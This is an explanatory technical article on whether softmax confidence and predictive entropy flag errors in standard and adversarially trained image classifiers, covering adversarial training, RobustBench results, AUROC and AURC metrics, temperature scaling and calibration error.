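# Confidence and entropy as error signals in standard and adversarially trained image classifiers

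## How the two kinds of classifier are trained and what they output

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or frog. It returns a class for every picture, and the user rarely has the correct label to check it against. If the network's output can show which answers are probably wrong, the user can pass those images to a person and accept the rest. The network already computes a probability for every class, so the size of the largest probability and the spread of all of them can serve as warning signs with little extra computation.

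The reliability of confidence and entropy as error signals depends on how the classifier was trained. A standard classifier learns from ordinary images, while an adversarially trained one learns from images that an algorithm has altered, within a fixed limit, to make it misclassify them. Both use the same formulas to turn an image into class probabilities.

### From an image to a probability

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

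$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 6.9 and each of nine other classes has a logit of 0. Since $e^{6.9}$ is about 992 and $e^0$ is 1, the terms sum to about 1,001, and "cat" gets a probability of 0.991. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest logit.

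Confidence is that highest probability, $\max_i p_i$. The logit margin is the gap between the largest and the second-largest logit, and it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities. Predictive entropy takes in all the classes at once:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. That maximum is 3.32 bits for ten classes and 9.97 bits for a thousand, so an entropy of 2 bits is high on a ten-class problem but fairly low on a thousand-class one.

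Here are three possible outputs of a ten-class network:

| Output | Probabilities | Confidence | Logit margin | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 0.991, then nine classes at 0.001 | 0.991 | 6.90 | 0.10 bits |
| Torn between two classes | 0.50, 0.46, then eight at 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.32 bits |
| Spread over all ten | 0.19, then nine at 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 3.27 bits |

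The nearly certain output ranks as the most certain on all three measures. The torn output ranks as more certain than the spread one on confidence and entropy, but less certain on logit margin, because its two leading classes have almost equal logits. Two outputs can also have the same confidence but different entropy. An output with 0.5 on each of two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. If the second half is instead divided evenly over nine classes, confidence stays at 0.5 and entropy rises to 2.58 bits.

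Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit raises the confidence of the spread output from 0.19 to 0.33 without changing the predicted class or making it more likely to be right. Confidence therefore partly reflects how large the logits grew in training, so calibration, the agreement between predicted probability and observed frequency, needs to be checked. The error-detection AUROC measures a separate property, whether right answers tend to score as more certain than wrong ones.

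### Standard training

Training needs a number that measures how bad an output is. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

$$L(x, y) = -\ln p_y(x)$$

The loss is 0.009 when the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.991, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 6.9 when it is 0.001. For each small batch of labelled images, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the loss fastest. It then changes the weights slightly in the opposite direction and moves on to the next batch, repeating this many thousands of times.

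The loss never quite reaches zero. Raising the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 still lowers it, so training keeps widening the logit margin on images that the network already classifies correctly. The loss covers only the training images and has no term for the images a short distance away that attacks use.

### Adversarial examples

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust a network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a single-step version called the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, according to the sign of its gradient. In the paper's best-known example, a network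 classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small to notice.

Their explanation is that networks behave largely linearly, and that small changes add up in high dimensions. For example, a score might be a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so if $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 of the pixel range, the score rises by about 96$m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and, if the weights are equal in size, typically move the score by less than 2$m$. This is why a network can tolerate random noise and still fail under an attack that changes no pixel by more than the noise did.

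Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks under attack could be highly confident in their errors, which makes confidence a less useful error signal. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with a mean confidence on errors of 97.6%. On a set of small colour photographs, it produced an error rate of 87.15%, and the wrong labels had an average probability of 96.6%. They also tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points in the space of images. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with low confidence. Such networks generalise poorly, however, so few people would choose one for photographs.

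An attack only means something if there is a limit on it, since an attacker with no limit could replace the panda with a real gibbon. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give the definition that most of the field uses. A perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if it belongs to an allowed set and the class with the highest score for $x + \delta$ differs from the correct class $y$. The most common allowed set puts a ceiling on the change to each pixel value:

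$$|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel value } j$$

The ceiling $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The usual budget for the small images of the CIFAR datasets is 8/255. Image files store colour values from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value move by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. Researchers chose these budgets so that an image's true class should stay the same within them. If the network's prediction changes within the budget, at least one of its predictions is therefore wrong.

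### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on attacked images. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave this idea its standard form, which the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains in plain words. Where standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the images, adversarial training looks for weights that minimise the average of the worst loss within the budget:

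$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The attacker's problem is the inner maximization, and the defender's is the outer minimization. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), used here to increase the loss rather than decrease it.

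In each step of adversarial training, the program takes a batch of labelled images and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then projects any pixel value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8, for example, a value that started at 120 must stay between 112 and 128, so if a shift takes it to 131, the projection returns it to 128. The program repeats the shift and projection several times, each time from the new position. It then computes the loss of the altered images against their original labels and changes the weights to lower that loss. Because the weights are now slightly different, the program has to search for new perturbations for the next batch.

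An adversarial training step with ten rounds of search takes eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one for an ordinary step. The network must also correctly classify a whole box of images around each training image, not just the image at the centre. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that this generally takes a larger model.

Random noise cannot replace the search for damaging perturbations in adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean MNIST images and one-step attacks, which cut its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another. The adversarially trained network's mean confidence on its remaining errors under attack was still 81.4%, so those errors were not easy to spot, at least with this early and fairly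 weak form of the method.

### The datasets, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most of the evidence on the two kinds of network comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. The commonly used version of ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers also use altered versions of these datasets to test classifiers on images that differ from the training data. For example, CIFAR-10-C applies noise, blur, fog and other non-adversarial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity.

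Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. It is harder to measure than accuracy on clean images because computing it exactly is intractable in general. An attack can find a perturbation that causes an error, but it cannot prove that none exists. The share of images still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can greatly overestimate it.

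AutoAttack is the usual solution to this problem. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between logits, which does not change when all logits are rescaled. A third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. The last, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate the sequence on 50 images in *RobustBench*, the software package for the leaderboard of the same name. The network classified 46 of the images correctly before the attacks. The cross-entropy attack broke 19 of these, and the attack on logit differences broke one of the remaining 27. This left a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under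 a plain PGD attack on the same images.

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks defended networks by the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other known attack has produced. Its organisers accept only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at the time of answering. Defences that break these rules often just make the attacks fail without making the network sturdier. These are the leading entries:

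| Dataset and budget | Best attacked accuracy (clean accuracy of the same entry) | Highest clean accuracy of a defended entry (its attacked accuracy) | Standard network: clean, attacked | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% (93.68%) | 95.23% (68.06%) | 94.78%, 0.0% | 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% (75.22%) | 85.21% (38.72%) | none listed | 3 April 2026 |
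| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.68% (78.62%) | 81.48% (58.50%) | 76.52%, 0.0% | 22 May 2026 |

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a very large convolutional network whose training data includes 300 million synthetic images. It seems to have stayed first since the spring. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists it first, and Bunzel found in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) that the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Progress on CIFAR-100 has been much slower, and RobustBench's top model for that dataset still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images.

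Two higher CIFAR-10 figures have been reported, but both are somewhat suspect. The leaderboard's second-placed network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel, who ranks by AutoAttack alone, calls it the most robust. An attack tailored to that defence lowers its score to 73.10%, which is why the leaderboard ranks it second. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised network, a type the leaderboard excludes. Randomness makes gradients noisy and standard attacks weaker, so this figure is not comparable with the others, even though the test used a version of AutoAttack meant for random networks.

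An adversarially trained network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images than a standard network of similar design. Bunzel compared 184 defended networks with standard networks of the same or a closely related design and found that the defended ones lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss shrinks to 14.0 points and the other two barely change. The best defended network on ImageNet beats the standard one on clean images only because it is a bigger and newer design. The leaderboard counts right and wrong answers but does not record confidence, so it does not show whether confidence helps detect a network's mistakes.

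Which network is more accurate on shifted images depends on the shift. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest fog, and the standard network got 74.4% right while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. But averaged over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the standard network gets 73.46% right and one network trained against the 8/255 budget gets 82.82%. Performance on clean, shifted and attacked images should therefore be judged separately, because the network that does better in one condition can do far worse in another.

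## Measuring how well a score separates right from wrong answers

A score works as an error signal when wrong answers tend to get lower values than right ones. Only the order of the values matters, so they need not be good probabilities. If a network gave 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 would catch every error. Researchers usually measure the ordering with the error-detection AUROC or a risk-coverage curve. The table lists ten invented predictions, from most to least confident, which are enough to work out both by hand. The last three columns show the results of accepting every answer down to that row and rejecting the rest.

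| Place | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 66.7% | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | 40% | 75.0% | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.85 | right | 50% | 80.0% | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 83.3% | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.70 | right | 70% | 85.7% | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 75.0% | 0.250 |
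| 9 | 0.55 | right | 90% | 77.8% | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 70.0% | 0.300 |

### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

Error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The error at 0.40 lies below all seven right answers, the error at 0.60 lies below six of them, and the error at 0.95 lies below only two. That puts 15 of the 21 pairs in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.71. A score with no relation to correctness gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves. The area under that curve equals the pair probability.)

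The risk-coverage curve describes what a user would experience at each threshold. Write $s_i$ for the certainty score of answer $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For $N$ answers and a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

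where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the same definitions for a whole population of images instead of a finite test set, and allows loss functions other than a plain count of errors.

Selective accuracy can fall as the user rejects more answers. In the toy set it falls from 85.7% at 70% coverage to 66.7% at 30%, because the stricter threshold rejects four right answers and keeps the confident error. This can happen with real networks too. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) plot error rate against coverage for EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large and accurate ImageNet classifier. The error rate never drops below 5%, and at low coverage it rises as the threshold gets stricter.

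The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower values are better. For a finite test set, it is the average of the selective risks over all $N$ coverages. In the table, this is the average of the last column, 0.187.

### What AURC and AUROC leave out

AURC depends on the network's accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks its answers. The toy network gets seven of ten answers right, so even a perfect ranking, with all three errors at the bottom, would have an AURC of 0.065. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, which is 0.30 here. A network with 95% accuracy and a score that ranks at random would therefore have an AURC of about 0.05, which is better than the toy network could achieve with a perfect score.

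An obvious repair is to subtract the AURC of the perfect ranking. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, show that this doesn't work. They take two imaginary networks that give every answer the same confidence, so that neither can rank at all. The one with 20% accuracy has an excess AURC of 0.32 and the one with 80% accuracy has 0.18, although the two scores are equally worthless. Cattelan and Silva go a step further and divide the excess by the distance between a random and a perfect ranking:

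$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

This gives 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the accuracy. The toy set gets 0.52.

AURC also puts a lot of weight on a few confident errors, and normalising does not fix this. An error raises the selective risk in its own row and every row below it, with the largest increases in the upper rows, where few answers have been accepted. The error in third place contributes 0.143 of the total 0.187, while the error in tenth place contributes 0.01. If the score had instead put five right answers first, then the three errors, then the last two right answers, accuracy would still be 70%. AUROC would still be 0.71, because 15 of the 21 pairs would still be in order, but AURC would fall to 0.146.

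Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found this happening on real data. On CIFAR-10, AURC favoured one method over another that was both more accurate and better at ranking, because of a handful of confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the dataset. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by all $N$ answers instead of by the accepted ones, and then averages over coverages. With accuracy $a$, the result (which they call AUGRC) is

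$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Both orderings of the toy set get 0.105. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets Traub and colleagues tested, which is a good reason not to give small AURC differences much weight.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't measure accuracy. If the answer in ninth place in the table were wrong instead of right, with its confidence still at 0.55, there would be six right answers and four errors. 20 of the 24 pairs would be in order, so AUROC would rise from 0.71 to 0.83. But selective accuracy would be the same at every coverage up to 80%, and worse at 90% and 100%. AUGRC would correctly get worse, from 0.105 to 0.12.

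Galil and colleagues discuss such an objection and reply that only an artificial network would produce the effect, since a real one that changed its answer would be unlikely to keep exactly the same confidence. They also argue that a network with poor accuracy and a perfect AUROC is worth having. In their example, one classifier is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, while another is right 40% of the time but reports 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for the accurate classifier and 1 for the inaccurate one, and a user who is free to abstain can use the inaccurate one without ever making an error. But a user who needs an answer for most images would be much better off with the accurate one.

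AUROC comparisons are harder to trust when the two networks were trained with different methods. Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on clean images. If the additional mistakes are mostly on images that would have received low confidence anyway, AUROC can rise even though the network is no more useful at any coverage. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that error-detection AUROCs are not comparable between networks at all, because each network has its own set of errors and so its own detection problem. Attacks tailored to each network make comparison harder still, because the networks are then also tested on different images.

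AUROC alone seems enough to compare how well each network's score orders its own answers. Choosing which network to use also requires their accuracy or, better, the selective accuracy of both at the same coverage. Galil and colleagues also use the largest coverage at which a network reaches a required accuracy. The choice of coverage can change which network is better. For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate over all images than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but only the transformer exceeds 95% selective accuracy, which it does at every coverage below 50%.

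### Entropy against confidence

With two classes, confidence and entropy always rank images identically. If the larger probability is $c$, the other is $1-c$, and the entropy is

$$h(c) = -c\log_2 c - (1-c)\log_2(1-c)$$

This falls steadily as $c$ goes from 0.5 to 1, so more confidence always means less entropy.

With more than two classes, confidence and entropy can rank images differently. Suppose a ten-class network assigns one image a probability of 0.6 for the top class and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, for an entropy of about 2.24 bits. It assigns a second image 0.55 for one class and 0.45 for another, for an entropy of about 0.99 bits. The first image has higher confidence, even though its higher entropy indicates more uncertainty. The better ranking for detecting errors depends on whether the network errs more often when one other class has a high probability or when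 many others each have a low one.

How far the scores can diverge depends on the number of classes. For $K$ classes, entropy splits into two parts,

$$H = h(c) + (1-c)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the remaining probability after rescaling it to sum to one. It lies between 0, when one rival has everything, and $\log_2(K-1)$, when all the rivals are equal. At a confidence of 0.6, entropy can therefore vary over a range of 1.27 bits with ten classes, 2.65 bits with a hundred and 3.99 bits with a thousand. At a confidence of 0.99 the range is only 0.03 bits with ten classes and 0.10 with a thousand. Disagreements should be rare when a network is nearly certain about most images and the list of classes is short.

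In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and scored the 10,000 clean test images. The network classified 92.92% of them correctly and made 708 errors. Its average confidence on a separate set of 1,000 images was 0.981. On the test images, the rank correlation between confidence and entropy rounded to 1.000, and the AUROC was 0.9230 for confidence and 0.9233 for entropy. Resampling the test images gave a range of -0.00002 to +0.00067 for the difference in AUROC, so it could be zero.

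Another score tested was the distance between the network's internal features for an image and the average features of the image's predicted class. The table shows how many errors each score failed to detect.

| Coverage | Errors accepted: confidence | Errors accepted: entropy | Errors accepted: feature distance | Selective accuracy with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 48 | 99.8% |
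| 70% | 43 | 43 | 157 | 99.4% |
| 80% | 98 | 98 | 269 | 98.8% |
| 90% | 283 | 281 | 461 | 96.9% |

Feature distance had an AUROC of 0.822, and adding it to confidence and entropy lowered the combined AUROC to 0.881. The distance measure was deliberately simple, so a better one might still help. The study used one network from one training run and no shifted or attacked images. Still, confidence and entropy were nearly identical, as one would expect from a ten-class network with outputs this close to 1.

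It does not hold for every ten-class network. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, took four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only the final layer on each of four datasets. Confidence had a higher average AUROC than entropy on CIFAR-10 (0.883 against 0.873), on the ten-class photographs of STL-10 (0.950 against 0.940) and on a six-class set of landscapes and buildings (0.892 against 0.884). Entropy was slightly ahead on four-class retinal scans (0.782 against 0.778). The gap on CIFAR-10 is probably wider here because these networks were less certain. They were right on 84% to 88% of the images and were well calibrated, so their average confidence must have been far below 0.98, leaving more probability for the other classes.

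*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence and entropy in video classifiers on four datasets of human action videos. Confidence had a higher AUROC on two datasets, by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, and entropy did on the other two, by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Results on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, favour confidence more clearly. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 pretrained classifiers, and plain entropy never improved the normalised AURC by more than 0.01 over plain confidence. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, confidence scored 0.184 and entropy 0.197. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, confidence scored 0.440 and entropy 0.597. EfficientNet-V2-XL is an extreme case, picked because its confidence had the worst AUROC in the survey by Galil and colleagues. Cattelan and Silva attribute entropy's worse scores to some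 networks leaving too much probability on classes that have almost no chance of being right. Entropy adds up all of those small contributions, so they affect it more than they affect confidence.

### Whether temperature changes the ranking

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$, fitted on held-out data to improve calibration. Sources disagree on whether it changes the order of the confidences. Kalita and Singh write that it does not change the ranking, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats it as a monotone method, unlike methods that re-rank the answers. Galil and colleagues report that it usually raises AUROC, which could not happen if the order stayed the same.

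The algebra settles the question. Let $g_j$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class $j$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top term gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. A larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature cannot change how examples rank by confidence. With three or more classes, confidence depends on a sum over the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others. Temperature changes how much each gap counts in that sum, so it can change the ranking.

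For example, a three-class network might classify two images, A and B. On image A, the second-highest logit is 1 below the highest, and the third is so far below that its class has negligible probability. On image B, the other two logits are both 1.5 below the highest.

| | Logit gaps | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1, very large | 0.731 | 0.881 |
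| Image B | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.909 |

Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. The classifier is more confident about image A at temperature 1 and about image B at temperature 0.5. The order switches at about 0.72, where $e^{-1/T}$ equals $2e^{-1.5/T}$. Applying an increasing function to the confidence itself would preserve the ranking, but temperature acts on the logits before the softmax, so two images with the same confidence can end up with different confidences.

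Lowering the temperature makes the closest rival count for more and the distant ones for less. As $T$ approaches zero, the ranking by confidence approaches the ranking by logit margin, as Cattelan and Silva point out. At very high temperatures, the ranking by confidence approaches a ranking by the average gap between the top logit and the others. The ranking by logit margin is the same at every temperature, because dividing the logits by $T$ divides every margin by $T$.

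The size of the effect varies enormously between networks. Cattelan and Silva fitted the temperature on 5,000 held-out images, once in the usual way for calibration and once to minimise AURC directly, and measured the normalised AURC on the remaining 45,000:

| Network | Score | $T = 1$ | $T$ fitted for calibration | $T$ fitted for AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Confidence | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
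| VGG16 | Entropy | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.184 |
| VGG16 | Logit margin | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Confidence | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Entropy | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.194 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 |

Changing the temperature barely affects how well confidence separates right from wrong answers on VGG16, but on EfficientNet-V2-XL it cuts the normalised AURC by more than half. Most of that reduction requires choosing the temperature for ranking rather than for calibration. The difference between entropy and confidence also disappears on both networks when each score uses its own best temperature, so much of entropy's apparent weakness came from the scale of the logits.

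The reports of no effect are consistent with this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that temperature scaling improved the expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs but brought the ranking no closer to a perfect one. Kalita and Singh report the same AUROC before and after scaling for three of their datasets, but for STL-10 it goes from 0.950 to 0.951, which contradicts the claim that the ranking never changes. Whether AUROC rises or falls depends largely on the fitted temperature. In the survey by Galil and colleagues, the networks that gained AUROC tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 more often lost some.

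## When low entropy implies accuracy

AUROC does not give the error rate among answers with a given entropy, such as 0.1 bits. To infer that rate from entropy, a user needs calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match observed frequencies. Some definitions of calibration are stricter than others, and how much low entropy guarantees about accuracy depends on which one the network meets.

### Calibrating the top answer and the whole vector

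A network's top answer is calibrated if, at every confidence $c$, a share $c$ of the answers are right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \max_i p_i = c) = c$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, which is the usual one for image classifiers. It does not check the probabilities of the other classes. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) gives the example of a three-class output of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the top answer is calibrated, answers with a confidence of 0.4 are right 40% of the time. The other 60% of the images could all belong to the second class, in which case the network should have chosen that class.

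Calibration of the whole vector rules this out. It requires that, among all images with the same output $v = (v_1, \dots, v_K)$, each class occurs exactly as often as its probability:

$$P(y = k \mid p(x) = v) = v_k \quad \text{for every class } k$$

Different papers call this joint, canonical or strong calibration. There are conditions of intermediate strength too. Classwise calibration checks the probability of each class separately. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes checking the top answer separately for each predicted class. Without that check, a network could answer "cat" and "dog" equally often with a confidence of 0.8, be right on 95% of the cats and 65% of the dogs, and still pass as calibrated. (The paper calls its condition top-label calibration, a name that other papers use for the plain version.)

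A calibrated probability describes a group of cases, not a single case. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that two calibrated forecasters can give a 60% and a 30% chance of rain for the same day. Each number is the fraction of days with rain among all the days when that forecaster gave that number, and the two forecasters' sets of days differ.

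### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the top answer is from being calibrated. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares mean confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. This is an invented example with 1,000 answers and three bins:

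| Confidence range | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.065. The network has a mean confidence of 78.5% and an accuracy of 74%, so it is overconfident by 4.5 points overall. The ECE is larger because the lowest bin is underconfident, and the ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so this gap adds to the others instead of offsetting them.

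Merging the two lower bins brings back some of the cancellation and reduces the ECE to 0.045, although the network hasn't changed. *V-ECE* (2026) treats the bins as a rough fit to the true accuracy at each confidence and shows that the resulting bias comes only from answers where the fit gets the direction of the miscalibration wrong. In the example, the merged bin counts 200 underconfident answers as overconfident, which lowers the ECE by 0.2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.02.

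The choice of bins can matter much more than this. Suppose a network gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.701 and gets 90% of them right, and gives the other half 0.699 and gets 50% right. Ten equal bins have an edge at 0.7 that separates the two halves, so the ECE is 0.199. With the fifteen bins that Guo and colleagues use, both halves fall into the same bin and the ECE is zero. If the network had given every answer a confidence of exactly 0.7, it would have been perfectly calibrated, so changing the confidences by 0.001 can move the true ECE from 0 to 0.199.

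More data does not fully solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a precise version of a known impossibility result: without assumptions about the data, no estimator of ECE is accurate for every possible distribution. They use the squared version of ECE, and for a network whose outputs cover a range around 0.5, the worst-case bias is at least 0.125 at any sample size. Their alternative, rankECE, uses no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, computes $r_i$ for each one (1 if right or 0 if wrong, minus the confidence), and averages the products of neighbours:

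$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} r_i\, r_{i+1}$$

Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so if the network is overconfident there, both residuals tend to be negative and their product tends to be positive. In the 0.7 example, nearly all neighbours come from the same half, and the average product is close to 0.199². On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE, and is far below it only if miscalibration varies sharply between nearby confidences. Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on simulated data and product reviews, not images, but it applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including whether a classifier's top answer is right.

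ECE is also hard to interpret when a network's accuracy is below 50%, as Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. Many networks fall below that level under attack. Such a network can have a fairly low ECE by being unsure about everything, even if it is more confident in its errors than in its few right answers.

### Fitting a temperature

To fit the temperature $T$, a program runs the trained network on held-out images with known labels and chooses the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss:

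$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\, \text{softmax}(z_i / T)_{y_i}$$

Cross-entropy is a sensible target because the true class probabilities minimise it in expectation. Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 4 on every image and classifies 90% of held-out images correctly. At temperature $T = 1$, its confidence is 0.982 and its average loss is 0.418. The loss is lowest, at 0.325, when the confidence is 0.9. This requires $4/T = \ln 9$, so $T$ is 1.82. If the network were right on 99% of the images, the best $T$ would be 0.87, and scaling would sharpen the probabilities instead of flattening them.

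Guo and colleagues report that the search for the temperature takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second. On a 110-layer network for CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix of fitted weights, raised it to 25.5% because it had too many parameters for the held-out set.

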